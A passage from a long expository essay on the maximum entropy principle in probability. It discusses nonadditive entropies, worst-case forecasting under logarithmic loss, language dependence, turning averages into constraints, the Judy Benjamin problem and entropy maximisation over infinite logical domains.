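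Physicists have argued about the same issue because some use other entropies for systems with strong correlations. The best known, proposed by Constantino Tsallis, has its maximum in the same place as U_q. *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (2013) argues that such entropies create links between events when the data contain none. Tsallis replied that Shore and Johnson's framework covers systems whose parts can be described without describing their interactions, and that his entropy is meant for other systems. *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment* (2015) answers that correlations should enter through the data or the starting distribution. In the Ising model of magnetism, for example, physicists put the correlations between neighbouring atoms into the constraints and then maximize ordinary entropy. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) adds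 that people usually fit q to the data, so the same data affect the starting assumptions and also serve as the evidence used to update them.

Jizba and Korbel defend the wider family by arguing that having no information about an interaction is not the same as having no correlations. They also give a quantum example in which the only information about two particles is the average b of a certain joint measurement. For b between about 0.41 and 0.5, maximizing Shannon's entropy predicts that the particles are entangled, meaning that they have correlations no classical description can reproduce, even though an unentangled state also fits the measurement. This does not happen when q is at least 2. The example shows that maximizing Shannon's entropy can predict entanglement that the data do not require. But the measurement involves both particles at once, so the example is less relevant to cases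 where the information concerns each part separately.

In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025) advise researchers in fields such as ecology and economics to use the wider family for strongly correlated systems. They judge whether Shannon's entropy is suitable by how the number of possible configurations grows as a system gets larger. Each additional coin doubles the number of ways a set of coins can land, so the growth is exponential and Shannon's entropy is suitable. In many complex systems the growth is slower or faster, and they argue that treating the parts as independent is then a mistake.

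That may be good advice for someone who knows how such a system behaves, but this knowledge is itself information. If correlations make most combinations impossible, the person can first remove those worlds, then maximize ordinary entropy over the rest. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) proposes a further axiom for identifying the right entropy from data, which also suggests that a particular value of q expresses something about the system. Someone without such data has no basis for choosing q = 2 over 1.5 or 3.

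The dispute continues, and *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) still treats the meaning of system independence as central to how far Shore and Johnson's argument applies. Uffink seems to be right that consistency alone does not lead to Shannon's entropy. The argument also requires the principle that things with no known link should be treated as independent. That principle is reasonable when no link is known, but it is a substantive choice that can be rejected without contradiction.

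### The forecast with the smallest worst-case loss

In the third argument, a forecaster announces probabilities q and receives a penalty of −ln qᵢ if world i is the real one. This penalty, called the logarithmic loss, is the surprise from the definition of entropy, measured in nats. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution P satisfies certain constraints, and wants to minimize the worst-case expected loss.

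Suppose the constraint fixes the average of a quantity f at F. The maximum entropy forecast is then p*ᵢ = exp(λf(i))/Z, and its loss in world i is

−ln p*ᵢ = ln Z − λf(i).

Averaging over any permitted P replaces f(i) with F, so the expected loss is ln Z − λF for every permitted P. Since p* is itself permitted, this value equals the expected loss of p* under p*, which is its entropy H(p*).

Now take any other forecast q. If the true distribution happens to be p*, the expected loss of q is

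H(p*) + D(p*, q),

where D, the relative entropy, is positive. So q does worse than p* under at least one permitted distribution, and its worst-case loss is larger. The same argument works with several constraints on averages.

For the die, the loss on face i is 3.283 − 0.371i nats. The expected loss is therefore 1.614 nats under any true distribution with an average of 4.5. The table compares this with the expected loss of the equal-step forecast.

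| True distribution, with an average of 4.5 | Maximum entropy forecast | Equal-step forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Half fours, half fives | 1.614 | 1.505 |
| Equal-step distribution | 1.614 | 1.595 |
| Maximum entropy distribution | 1.614 | 1.635 |
| 30 percent ones, 70 percent sixes | 1.614 | 1.942 |

The equal-step forecast does better if the throws are all fours and fives, but much worse if they are all ones and sixes. A forecaster who puts all the probability on four and five risks an infinite loss, because every other face has a forecast probability of 0.

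Flemming Topsøe published this result in 1979. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) give the short proof above and extend the result to closed and convex sets of distributions under very general conditions. They treat the problem as a game in which Nature chooses the true distribution to make the loss large and the forecaster chooses q to make it small. The maximum entropy distribution is the best choice for both players.

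Grünwald and Dawid do not claim that this proves people should maximize entropy. They point out that all methods based on the worst case have problems. One is that a real die is no more likely to have a particular distribution just because it would hurt the forecaster most. A gambler who thinks a die with only ones and sixes is very unlikely might reasonably prefer the equal-step forecast, but would then be relying on something beyond the reported average. For someone with only that average to rely on, the worst case at least gives a definite standard that doesn't require probabilities for the permitted distributions.

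### Why the loss should be logarithmic

A different loss can lead to a different forecast. Suppose the penalty is the squared error, the sum of (qᵢ − 1)² for the world that occurs and qⱼ² for every other world. The equal-step forecast then has an expected loss of 0.776 under every distribution with an average of 4.5, and any other forecast has a larger worst case. Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss function has its own version of entropy, which for logarithmic loss is Shannon's, and that under suitable conditions the forecaster minimizes the worst-case expected loss by maximizing that version.

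Logarithmic loss is clearly right for some problems. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/qᵢ) bits for a message to which its designer gave probability qᵢ, so the expected loss is the expected message length. If a gambler always stakes everything in proportion to the probabilities they assign, the long-run growth of their capital depends on the average logarithm of those probabilities. But people often have to form beliefs without knowing what they will use them for.

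Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, argue that logarithmic loss is the right default in that situation. They require four things of a default loss:

1. Full belief in something true costs nothing.
2. The loss grows as belief in the true statement falls.
3. The loss from a true statement depends only on how strongly the person believed that statement.
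4. When two statements are independent according to the person's beliefs, the loss when both are true is the sum of the separate losses.

Let f(x) be the loss from believing a true statement to degree x. Two independent statements with degrees of belief x and y have a joint degree of belief xy, so the fourth condition requires f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The function turns products into sums, as in Shore and Johnson's proof, and the other conditions leave only f(x) = −k ln x, where k is a positive constant that sets the scale.

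The third condition excludes the squared error, which also depends on how the person divided the remaining probability among the false alternatives. This condition is open to doubt, because if the die shows a six, someone who thought the only alternative was a five was arguably closer to the truth than someone who thought it was a one. However, Landes and Williamson defend the conditions only for cases where the person has no information about the real loss, and in those cases any particular measure of closeness seems hard to justify. The fourth condition also seems natural, but the result no longer follows if the loss doesn't add up in the way it requires, as with the squared error.

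Grünwald and Dawid compare forecasts that are already probability distributions, whereas Landes and Williamson start with degrees of belief that need not obey the laws of probability. They add up the expected losses on all propositions, including ones such as "the throw is even", and show that the beliefs with the smallest worst-case loss obey these laws and fit the evidence. This gives a single argument for several requirements that philosophers usually defend separately.

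The result is not quite the ordinary maximum entropy principle, however. Because every proposition counts, the beliefs maximize a generalized entropy that depends on how much weight each way of dividing up the worlds receives. In one of their examples there are three possible worlds, in which a quantity has the values 1, 2.75 and 7.1, and its average is 1.7. Ordinary entropy gives the second world a probability of about 0.286. An entropy that adds up −P log P over all propositions gives it about 0.333. To get back to the ordinary version, Landes and Williamson add the requirement that extending the language with a new claim, about which there is no information, should not change existing beliefs. The centre of mass rule fails the same requirement. (Scott Garrabrant has also used a worst-case score, for sentences of logic.)

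### Three meanings of "adds nothing"

These arguments support different claims about the person who adopts the maximum entropy distribution. According to the counting argument, this person expects what is most typical among the sequences that fit the information, so they add nothing in the sense that they don't expect the die's history to be unusual. That expectation can be wrong about a particular die, and it depends on treating all sequences as equally likely beforehand.

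The axioms concern the person's method of inference. Someone who follows them adds nothing in the sense that their probabilities never depend on labels, irrelevant reports or links for which they have no evidence. This doesn't require repeated throws, but it does require the principle that unlinked claims should be treated as independent.

The worst-case argument is about what the person stands to lose. They add nothing in the sense that they don't rely on the true distribution being one of the more favourable ones their information permits. The safest forecast depends on the loss function, so switching from logarithmic to squared loss can change it even if the information and the number of sequences stay the same.

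This last sense is the easiest to apply to the trillionth prime, which has no history of throws and only one last digit. Someone who has narrowed that digit to 1, 3, 7 or 9 and gives each a probability of 1/4 will lose ln 4, about 1.39 nats, whichever is correct. Any other division gives at least one of the four digits a probability below 1/4, and so risks a larger loss.

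## Choosing the possibilities and stating the information

The probability of 1/4 for each digit depends on listing 1, 3, 7 and 9 as four separate worlds. Someone who only wants to know whether the trillionth prime ends in 3 might list two worlds, "3" and "not 3". Maximum entropy would then give 3 a probability of 1/2, although this person has the same information about primes. So assumptions can enter when a person chooses the worlds and when they turn what they know into constraints, before they maximise entropy.

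### Listing the worlds

Suppose someone is about to draw a ball and knows only that it is red, blue or green. Red has a probability of 1/3 if the worlds are the three colours, and 1/2 if they are "red" and "not red". The 1/2 is wrong because indifference applies only to worlds that the information does not distinguish, and this person knows that "not red" covers two colours. But someone who also distinguishes light green from dark green has four worlds and gives red a probability of 1/4. The number of colours a person distinguishes depends on their vocabulary, which need not have anything to do with the ball.

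The forum post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* gives a version with a die. One person records every face and another records only whether the die shows a six, so they start with probabilities of 1/6 and 1/2 for a six. The post's remedy is to minimise relative entropy from a starting distribution that gives "six" 1/6 and "not six" 5/6, because "not six" lumps five faces together. Similarly, the total of two dice has eleven possible values, so equal probabilities would give a total of 7 a probability of 1/11. But the dice can land in 36 ways, six of which add up to 7, so the starting distribution should give it 1/6. This works because the person knows how many finer worlds each coarse one contains, and otherwise they would have to guess the starting distribution.

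Even with a constraint, the probabilities still depend on the list of worlds. For the die that averages 4.5, we can split the six into two worlds, according to whether its rows of pips run closer to north–south or to east–west. Maximising entropy over the resulting seven worlds, still with an average of 4.5, raises the probability of a six from 0.347 to 0.420. A practical check is to split or merge some worlds in a way that the information has no bearing on, then repeat the calculation. If a probability changes, it depended partly on the list.

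People can also disagree about whether to spread belief over worlds at all. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016) examines the philosopher Masterton's proposal to spread it evenly over the distributions that fit the evidence, and shows that this is the centre of mass rule. Unrelated claims can change that rule's answers. Adding statements about the chances themselves to the language does not change them, but it can change the answers maximum entropy gives. So neither rule is independent of the language in every respect. When the worlds come from sentences of logic, the corresponding choice is which sentences to treat as basic units.

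### Continuous quantities

Lengths and temperatures make the problem worse, because there is no finite list of values to start from. Suppose we know only that a square plate has a side between 1 and 3 centimetres. If we spread probability evenly over the side, the side is shorter than 2 centimetres with probability 1/2. But the same information puts the area between 1 and 9 square centimetres, and the side is shorter than 2 centimetres exactly when the area is less than 4 square centimetres. If we spread probability evenly over the area, the probability that the side is shorter than 2 centimetres is 3/8.

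The obvious formula for the entropy of a continuous distribution with density p is −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx. For a square plate with side s, switching from side to area divides the density at each point by 2s, which adds the average of ln 2s to the entropy. That average depends on p, so the distribution with the greatest entropy for the side generally isn't the one with the greatest entropy for the area.

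The standard reply is to supply a reference measure m and maximise

−∫ p(x) ln [p(x)/m(x)] dx.

Switching from side to area divides both p and m by 2s, so their ratio and the answer stay the same. Jaynes derived this formula by covering the range with a finite number of points and letting that number grow. Here m describes how densely the points lie in each part of the range.

If there are no constraints and m totals 1, the formula is greatest when p = m. The measure m is therefore the person's belief state before using any information. The International Union of Crystallography calls it the "prior prejudice" in its reference tables.

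Sometimes m does express information, such as the number of ways two dice can produce each total. Jaynes also looked for changes of description that leave a problem the same. If someone knows so little about the plate that changing the unit of length would make no difference, the density should be proportional to 1/s. This gives a probability of about 0.63 that the side is shorter than 2 centimetres, whether we work with sides or areas. But the premise may not hold for someone who already knows that the side is between 1 and 3 centimetres. It seems fair to count m as information when someone can say where it came from, and as an assumption otherwise. People have to write the assumption down to use the formula, but the formula does not justify it.

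### Turning an average into a constraint

People who agree about the worlds still have to state their information correctly. A report that past throws averaged 4.5 describes the throws, while a constraint that the expected value is 4.5 is a condition on a belief state. In practice people nearly always have data and create the constraint by setting the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argues that Jaynes's justification for this step is unsatisfactory. Other ways of turning data into constraints can lead to very different probabilities.

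Suppose someone knows that a die is fair and learns that two throws of it averaged 4.5. Four pairs of throws have that average, all equally likely, so the first throw was a 3, 4, 5 or 6, each with probability 1/4. The maximum entropy formula instead assigns a probability of about 5 percent to a 1, which is impossible here, and about 35 percent to a 6.

The correct distribution also has an expected value of 4.5, so it satisfies the constraint. Its entropy is lower, at 1.386 nats compared with 1.614, because the person also knows that there were only two throws, which the constraint leaves out. If they take the 36 possible pairs of throws as worlds and remove the 32 that don't add up to 9, maximum entropy gives the right answer, so the mistake was in stating the information. Porta Mana accepts that a defender could add the missing constraint, but prefers ordinary probability theory because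 its calculations rule out the impossible faces without anyone having to notice them first.

He also considers a single throw. If one throw "averages" 5, it was certainly a five, but the maximum entropy formula gives a five a probability of only 25.5 percent and a six 47.8 percent. If someone reports that one throw averaged 3.5, the report must be false, yet the formula gives all six faces equal probabilities. Contradictory constraints have no solution, but here discarding the number of throws removed the contradiction.

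For a fair die whose throws averaged 4.5, the table compares the exact probabilities for one of those throws with the maximum entropy distribution. The difference between them shrinks as the number of throws grows.

| Face | 2 throws | 4 throws | 10 throws | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
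| 4 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.176 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.334 | 0.347 |

The reason is the number of ways the other throws can make up the total. With ten throws the total is 45. If the first throw is a 1, the other nine must add up to 44, which they can do in 39,303 ways. If it is a 2, they must add up to 43, which they can do in 63,999 ways, or 1.63 times as many. Going from a 5 to a 6 multiplies the number of ways by 1.35. With more throws, one extra pip on the first throw makes less difference to the average required of the others, so these factors get closer to each other. In the limit they all equal 1.449, and a constant factor from each face to the next gives the exponential form.

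Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, traces this argument to Boltzmann, whose version has a small physical system in place of the single throw and its much larger surroundings in place of the other throws. Shalizi concludes that maximum entropy often works because it is a shortcut for an exact calculation about large samples, and calls the practice of equating expected values with observed averages "completely unmotivated" by logic or probability theory.

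### Predicting a new throw

All of this concerns a throw that contributed to the average. For a new throw, someone certain that the die is fair can ignore the earlier average, but someone who is unsure needs beliefs about how the die might be loaded, and the prediction depends on those beliefs. If six throws all came up six, the maximum entropy formula gives another six a probability of 100 percent. Porta Mana finds this unreasonable and prefers a model that gives about 25 percent, because he thinks it is hard to make a die whose probabilities are far from equal.

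That model gives the maximum entropy answer for new throws as well, once there are enough observed throws. But another family of models assumes that the probability of a face on the next throw depends only on the number of throws so far and on how often that face has come up. With suitable settings and very many throws, it leads to the distribution that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the entropy. For an average of 4.5, the probability of a six is then about 0.39 instead of 0.35. So even a very long record doesn't make the maximum entropy distribution the only reasonable forecast.

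Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, agrees that people should not simply equate averages with expected values, but does not see this as a flaw in maximum entropy. If someone knows that the average is the relevant quantity, they can keep the exponential form, treat its multiplier λ as unknown and estimate it from the data with Bayes' rule. With n throws, the most probable value of λ satisfies

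expected value = observed average + (1/n) × d ln p(λ)/dλ,

where p(λ) is the person's prior density for the multiplier. If they think the die is probably close to fair, they might use a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After two throws that average 4.5, the expected value for the next throw is then only 3.56. After a thousand throws with the same average, it is 4.46. Caticha points out that Jaynes left out the term with the prior, and so concluded that equating the two values is always justified.

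### Which average to use

Anyone with a full record of the throws can also calculate the average of the squares, the cubes or any other function of the numbers thrown. The data alone don't determine which of these averages to use as constraints. If the frequency of every face is constrained, the result is just the observed frequencies. Constraining only the average number of pips amounts to claiming that nothing else in the record matters for prediction.

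Caticha therefore asks whether the person knows that the constrained quantity is relevant and whether they know its value. Physicists often know that a quantity is relevant without knowing its value. For a gas in thermal equilibrium, they know that the relevant quantity is the expected energy, but not exactly what it is. They derive a family of distributions, one for each possible value, and then measure the temperature to find the right one. Someone who knows an expected value, but not whether it is relevant, should still use it, though the predictions may be poor. If they know neither, they have no constraint to impose.

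Jaynes proposed a criterion by which physicists can often tell that a quantity is relevant. If an experiment gives the same result every time, the details that varied between runs cannot have affected the result. A statistician with a table of data usually has no such evidence. Shalizi adds that constraints on averages always lead to the exponential form, which many distributions found in practice do not have.

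He also describes a warning sign that appears in some models of random networks. The maximum entropy distribution puts most of its probability on two very different kinds of network, with the required average in between. The expected value then matches the observed average, but networks like the observed one are extremely improbable. A user can detect this by checking how probable the actual data are under the calculated distribution.

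### Judy Benjamin

In 1981, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen posed a problem in which the information is a conditional probability. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, has landed somewhere in a region divided into a Blue half and a Red half. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second area, and she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She then hears by radio that if she is in Red, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area, and she hears nothing about Blue.

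Let b be her new probability for Blue. The relative entropy with respect to her old distribution is

D = b ln(2b) + (1 − b)[ln(2(1 − b)) + k],

where k = 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5, or about 0.131, measures how far a 3-to-1 split departs from an even one. D is smallest when (1 − b)/b = e^(−k), which is about 0.877. Blue therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.533. The Red headquarters area gets 0.351 and the other Red area 0.117.

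Critics find this hard to accept because Judy has learned only about where she would be if she were in Red. They think she should leave the probability of Blue at 0.5. The maximum entropy answer has an entropy of 1.909 bits and theirs has 1.906, but the principle always selects the larger, however small the difference.

Wallis's procedure helps explain the rise. Suppose we throw grains at random onto the four areas and keep only the results in which the Red grains split 3 to 1 in favour of headquarters. Four grains in Red split this way 25 percent of the time, but eight do so only 11 percent of the time. Results with fewer grains in Red are therefore more likely to have this split, so the ones we keep tend to have more grains in Blue.

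Defenders of maximum entropy can point out that conditioning has a similar effect. If Judy had learned for certain that she was not in the second Red area, she would have ruled it out and raised the probability of Blue to 2/3. For odds of 3 to 1, maximum entropy gives a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, which approaches 2/3 as the odds grow. A proof that A implies B lowers the probability of A in the same way. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* argues that an approach based on independence assumptions supports maximum entropy, although one would expect it to support the critics, and that the critics misapply those assumptions.

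Another defence is that if Judy thinks the message has no bearing on whether she is in Red, she should state this as a constraint. Fixing the probability of Red at 0.5 gives the critics' answer. This seems reasonable, but she then has to decide what the message implies before she can use the principle. If headquarters knows only which way a truck would have turned after entering Red, 0.5 is right. If headquarters picked out her situation from many random landings because the Red ones happened to split 3 to 1, as in Wallis's procedure, 0.533 is right. She can't tell which is the case from the odds alone.

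### Friedman and Shimony's theorem

Blue would also have risen to 0.533 if the odds had been 3 to 1 in favour of the second Red area. Only even odds leave it at 0.5. So if Judy knows she will receive a message of this form, she also knows it can raise her probability for Blue but never lower it. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had found a similar problem with averages in 1971.

Suppose someone knows nothing about a die and gives "3 or 4" a probability of 1/3. If they learn that the expected value is 4.5, maximum entropy lowers this probability to about 0.279 (0.114 for 3 plus 0.165 for 4). Any other expected value except 3.5 also lowers it, because the exponential form tilts the distribution towards one end and takes probability away from the middle faces.

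If the person treats learning the expected value as an ordinary event, the laws of probability require their present probability for "3 or 4" to equal the average of the probabilities they would have after each possible report, weighted by how likely each report is. The probability would be 1/3 after a report of 3.5 and lower after any other report. The average can therefore be 1/3 only if the person, who began by knowing nothing about the die, is already certain that its expected value is 3.5. Caticha also describes a version for physics, in which complete ignorance about a system leads to certainty that it is infinitely hot.

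A bookmaker can exploit someone who plans to follow the rule but is not certain of the expected value in advance. They would pay 33 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next throw is a 3 or 4. After learning that the expected value is 4.5, they would sell it back for 28 cents. They would also lose money if they learned any other value except 3.5, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know more about the die than they do.

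The usual reply, from Jaynes, is that a fixed expected value is not an event in the space of single throws. If there is no event to condition on, the theorem does not apply. Hunter (1985), in *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference*, distinguishes the role of probability theory, which determines which beliefs are consistent at one time, from that of maximum entropy, which determines how to change them when new information arrives.

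This reply is only partly convincing. "Someone will tell me that the past throws averaged 4.5" is an event, and a person can ask how likely it is before hearing the report. The reply therefore works only when the constraint doesn't come from something the person could have observed or heard. This is why Uffink thinks that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on how we turn data into constraints.

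Caticha argues instead that someone who knows nothing about the die has no reason to think the average number of pips is the relevant quantity. On a three-faced die, averaging over the unknown expected value makes a 2 less likely than the other faces. If we relabel the faces in a cycle, the same reasoning makes a 1 less likely instead. The reasoning therefore assumes which quantity matters, despite the apparent ignorance. A person who knows that the average number of pips matters should give the middle face a probability below 1/3 from the start, which removes the contradiction.

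The theorem is also relevant to justifying maximum entropy by counting sequences. Someone who gives equal weight to every sequence of 1,000 throws is about 95 percent sure that the average throw will be within 0.11 of 3.5, so Friedman and Shimony's strange conclusion is nearly true for them. But someone who suspected from the start that the die was loaded would have given an average of 4.5 a much higher probability, and cannot justify maximum entropy this way.

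### Keeping a set of distributions

A person could keep all the distributions that fit the information instead of choosing one. Philosophers call this imprecise probability, and *Invariant Equivocation* names Joyce and Gaifman among its supporters. For the die that averages 4.5, the probability of a six then ranges from 0 to 0.7, and that of a one from 0 to 0.3. A person who knows nothing about the colour of a ball gives red the range from 0 to 1, whether they list two colours or twenty. In this sense, keeping the whole set adds less to the information than choosing any single distribution, including the one with maximum entropy.

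The person still has to decide what belongs in the set. *Invariant Equivocation* discusses a case where the evidence shows that a statement is already settled but not whether it is true, so its chance must be 0 or 1. If the set contains only those two values, the person cannot express being equally unsure of both answers. Williamson avoids this by also allowing every mixture of the two, including a probability of 1/2.

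The larger drawback of a range is that it may not determine what the person should do. Suppose a ticket costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if the die shows a six. Someone with the maximum entropy probability of 0.347 should buy it. For someone with the range from 0 to 0.7, the expected result is anywhere from a loss of 30 cents to a gain of 40 cents, so they need a further rule to decide. If the rule is to choose the action with the best worst-case expectation, they decline.

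That rule can make a person miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose they give red the probability range from 0 to 1, and someone offers them a 40-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the ball is red. They decline, because in the worst case they expect to lose the 40 cents. Later someone offers them a 40-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the ball is not red, and they decline for the same reason. Buying both would have gained them 20 cents whatever the colour. They could avoid this by considering both offers together, but only if they know the second is coming.

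Similarly, suppose someone offers them a prize for naming the last digit of the trillionth prime, and they keep every distribution over the four candidates. Each guess then has a worst-case probability of 0 of being right, so the rule gives them no reason to name any digit rather than not answer. Choosing a digit at random is better, since it gives them a 1/4 chance of the prize whatever the digit is, but then they act much as someone with equal probabilities could.

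Forecasting gives a more direct reason to use maximum entropy. If the person has to announce one distribution and chooses it by its worst-case expected loss, Grünwald and Dawid's theorem shows that the maximum entropy distribution is best for logarithmic loss, though a different one is sometimes best for other losses. If they keep the whole set of distributions, they can wait to choose until they know the loss, but they then need to justify using the worst case.

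A set that is too wide also prevents learning. Suppose someone keeps every possible distribution over long sequences of draws with replacement, and then sees a thousand red balls. Some of the distributions that allow for a thousand reds make the next ball almost certainly red, and others make it almost certainly not red, so the probability of red on the next draw still ranges from 0 to 1. To learn from the draws, they would have had to exclude some of those distributions beforehand.

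## Using general statements of logic as premises

The person who narrowed the last digit of the trillionth prime to 1, 3, 7 or 9 relied on the general statement that every prime above 5 ends in one of those digits. This statement covers infinitely many numbers, but the calculations so far have needed a finite list of worlds. Logicians have extended maximum entropy to premises that begin with "for all" or "there exists". Their main difficulty is that the entropies they want to compare are infinite.

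### Infinitely many objects

Each object in an infinite sequence either has or lacks a property U, so there are 2ⁿ possible worlds for the first n objects. Someone who gives these worlds equal probabilities, for every n, treats each object like the toss of a fair coin. This fair-coin distribution, which Williamson calls the equivocator function, has an entropy of n bits over the first n objects. If each object instead has U with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the entropy is about 0.47n bits.

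For 100 objects, the two entropies are 100 and 47 bits, so the second belief state involves more assumptions. Over all the infinitely many objects, both entropies are infinite and no longer distinguish the two belief states. The formula −Σ p log p also fails, because a complete world now specifies the outcomes of infinitely many tosses. Every world therefore has probability 0 under the fair-coin distribution, and every term in the sum is 0.

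General statements also need a rule that connects them to particular objects. The usual rule is the Gaifman condition, which says that the probability of "everything is U" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n objects are all U. Similarly, the probability of "something is U" is the limit of the probability that at least one of the first n objects is U. The condition assumes that every object has a number or a name. Under this condition, the probabilities of statements about particular objects determine the probabilities of all general statements.

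### Two constructions

Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2021), in *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture*, compare two ways to maximise entropy in this setting. Barnett and Paris proposed the first, which works through finite domains:

1. Pretend that only the first n objects exist. Replace "everything is U" with "object 1 is U and object 2 is U", and so on up to object n. Replace "something is U" with the same list joined by "or".
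2. Find the maximum entropy distribution over the worlds for these n objects, subject to the rewritten premises.
3. Let n grow. For each statement about particular objects, take the value that its probability approaches.
4. Obtain the probabilities of general statements from Gaifman's condition.

Williamson's construction keeps the infinite domain throughout:

1. Consider all the belief states about the whole domain that satisfy the premises as written.
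2. For each of them, calculate the entropy over the first n objects, for every n.
3. Rank one belief state above another if its entropy is higher for every n from some point on.
4. Adopt a belief state that no other outranks.

Williamson calls such a belief state maximal. It need not be a maximum, because the entropies of two belief states can keep overtaking each other as n grows, and then neither state ranks above the other. In the example above, the fair-coin distribution has the higher entropy for every n, so this problem does not arise.

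The first construction is easier to calculate with. When a person is certain of the premises, step 2 just removes the worlds that violate them and gives the rest equal probabilities. The table shows the results for four premises, where the person is certain of each except the second, which has probability 0.7.

| Premise | Statement | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is U | Object 1 is U | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
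| Everything is U (probability 0.7) | Object 1 is U | 0.829 | 0.845 | 0.850 | 0.85 |
| If anything is U, object 3 is U | Object 3 is U | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Every U is V | Object 1 is U | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1/3 |

The first premise removes only the world in which nothing is U. With three objects, that is one world in eight, but its share shrinks quickly as the number of objects grows. In the limit the premise changes nothing, because the fair-coin distribution already makes it certain that something is U.

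In the second case, the world in which all n objects are U gets probability 0.7 and the other worlds share 0.3. The limit is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

The third result is harder to accept, because the person ends up certain that object 3 is U even though the premise is also true if nothing is U. With ten objects, the premise is true in 512 worlds where object 3 is U and in only one where nothing is U. The certainty about object 3 therefore comes from the person's earlier certainty that something is U, which nobody had given them as information.

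### "Every U is V"

The last premise in the table, "Every U is V", needs a second property, V. Each object can be both U and V, U only, V only, or neither. The premise rules out "U only" and leaves three combinations for each object, so 3ⁿ of the 4ⁿ worlds for n objects remain. Equal probabilities over these worlds make the objects independent and give each remaining combination a probability of 1/3. U appears in one of the three combinations and V in two, so the premise lowers the probability that an object is U from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the probability that it is V from 1/2 to 2/3.

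Conditioning on the premise cannot produce this answer because it would require dividing by 0. Under the fair-coin distribution, the first n objects satisfy the premise with probability (3/4)ⁿ, which is about 3 in 10 trillion for a hundred objects and approaches 0 as n grows. The two constructions avoid the division and give the same answer.

The premise makes U less likely because it removes one of the two ways of being U and leaves both ways of not being U. Someone who thinks a premise about what U's are like should not affect how common they are could instead keep U at 1/2 and give "V only" and "neither" 1/4 each. The entropy would then be 1.5 bits per object, compared with log₂ 3, or about 1.585, for the maximal belief state. The difference of 0.085 bits per object adds up to 85 bits over a thousand objects, and any lasting difference is enough to put the maximal state higher in Williamson's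 ranking. Critics disliked the same effect on probabilities in the Judy Benjamin problem, and the same reply applies here: a person who knows how common U's are should add that as a premise.

The answer also depends on which properties are basic in the language. Suppose V means "striped or spotted", and the language has separate words for the two patterns, which may occur together. Each object then has eight possible combinations of properties. The premise removes one of them, and U appears in three of the remaining seven, so the probability of U is 3/7 instead of 1/3.

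Williamson accepts this kind of dependence. He argues that languages evolve to represent the world efficiently, so the available words are a form of implicit evidence. This is plausible for words that people have long used successfully, but much less plausible for a formal language newly invented to state a single problem. Adding a property that the premises do not mention is harmless here, because it doubles both the number of surviving combinations with U and the number without U.

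### The entropy-limit conjecture

The conjecture is that whenever the first construction gives a definite belief state that satisfies the premises, that belief state is also the only maximal one. If the conjecture is true, a person can calculate with finite domains and still rely on a definition that doesn't mention them. Landes and colleagues also think it would support the idea of a single correct inductive logic, meaning a logic for conclusions that the premises make probable but don't prove.

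Logicians have proved the conjecture for several kinds of premises:

- premises held with certainty that mention only properties of single objects, such as "every U is V";
- premises held with certainty that consist of "there exist" followed by a condition with no further "for all" or "there exists";
- premises of the same form with "for all", provided that the limit in the first construction exists;
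- a single premise with a probability between 0 and 1, if the conjecture holds both for the premise and for its negation.

In the last case, the answer is a weighted average of the answers for the premise and its negation, as in Jeffrey conditioning and the calculation of 0.85 above. Landes and colleagues also prove the conjecture for certain cases in which the finite entropies approach those of the limiting belief state fast enough. One of their examples is "every object bears the relation R to some object". With n objects, a fraction (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ⁿ of the worlds satisfies this premise. The fraction is 0.56 for two objects and 0.99 for ten, so in the limit the premise again changes nothing. In his 2023 survey, Williamson still counts the general conjecture among the field's central open questions.

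For some premises, at least one of the constructions fails. Reversing the order of the quantifiers in the last example gives "some object bears R to every object". Rafiee Rad proved that for any belief state satisfying this premise, another that also satisfies it has greater entropy. Roughly, this is because the first n objects involve n² yes-or-no facts about R, and if the object that bears R to everything is among them, n of those facts are settled, which lowers the entropy by about n bits. The person can reduce the expected loss by making it more likely that this object has a high number. They can always move the probability further out, but the limit of doing so is the fair-coin distribution, which gives the premise probability 0.

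When there is no maximal belief state, Williamson uses the whole set of belief states that satisfy the premises and draws only the conclusions that hold in all of them. This is the imprecise approach, which has the drawbacks for choosing between actions described earlier.

The first construction also has a problem with premises that only an infinite domain can satisfy. Suppose that nothing comes before itself, that if one object comes before a second and the second before a third, then the first comes before the third, and that every object comes before some other. Among finitely many objects, such a series would have to end or return to an earlier object, so no world satisfies the premises for any n, and there is nothing to maximise. Step 4 matters for a related reason. If the premises require only that the objects stand in a strict line, all n! orders are equally likely, and object 1 is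 last with probability 1/n. As n grows, the probability that any particular object has another after it tends to 1, so Gaifman's condition gives probability 1 to the general statement that every object has another after it. Taking the limit of the general statement's probability directly would give 0 instead, because every finite line has a last object.

### Random worlds

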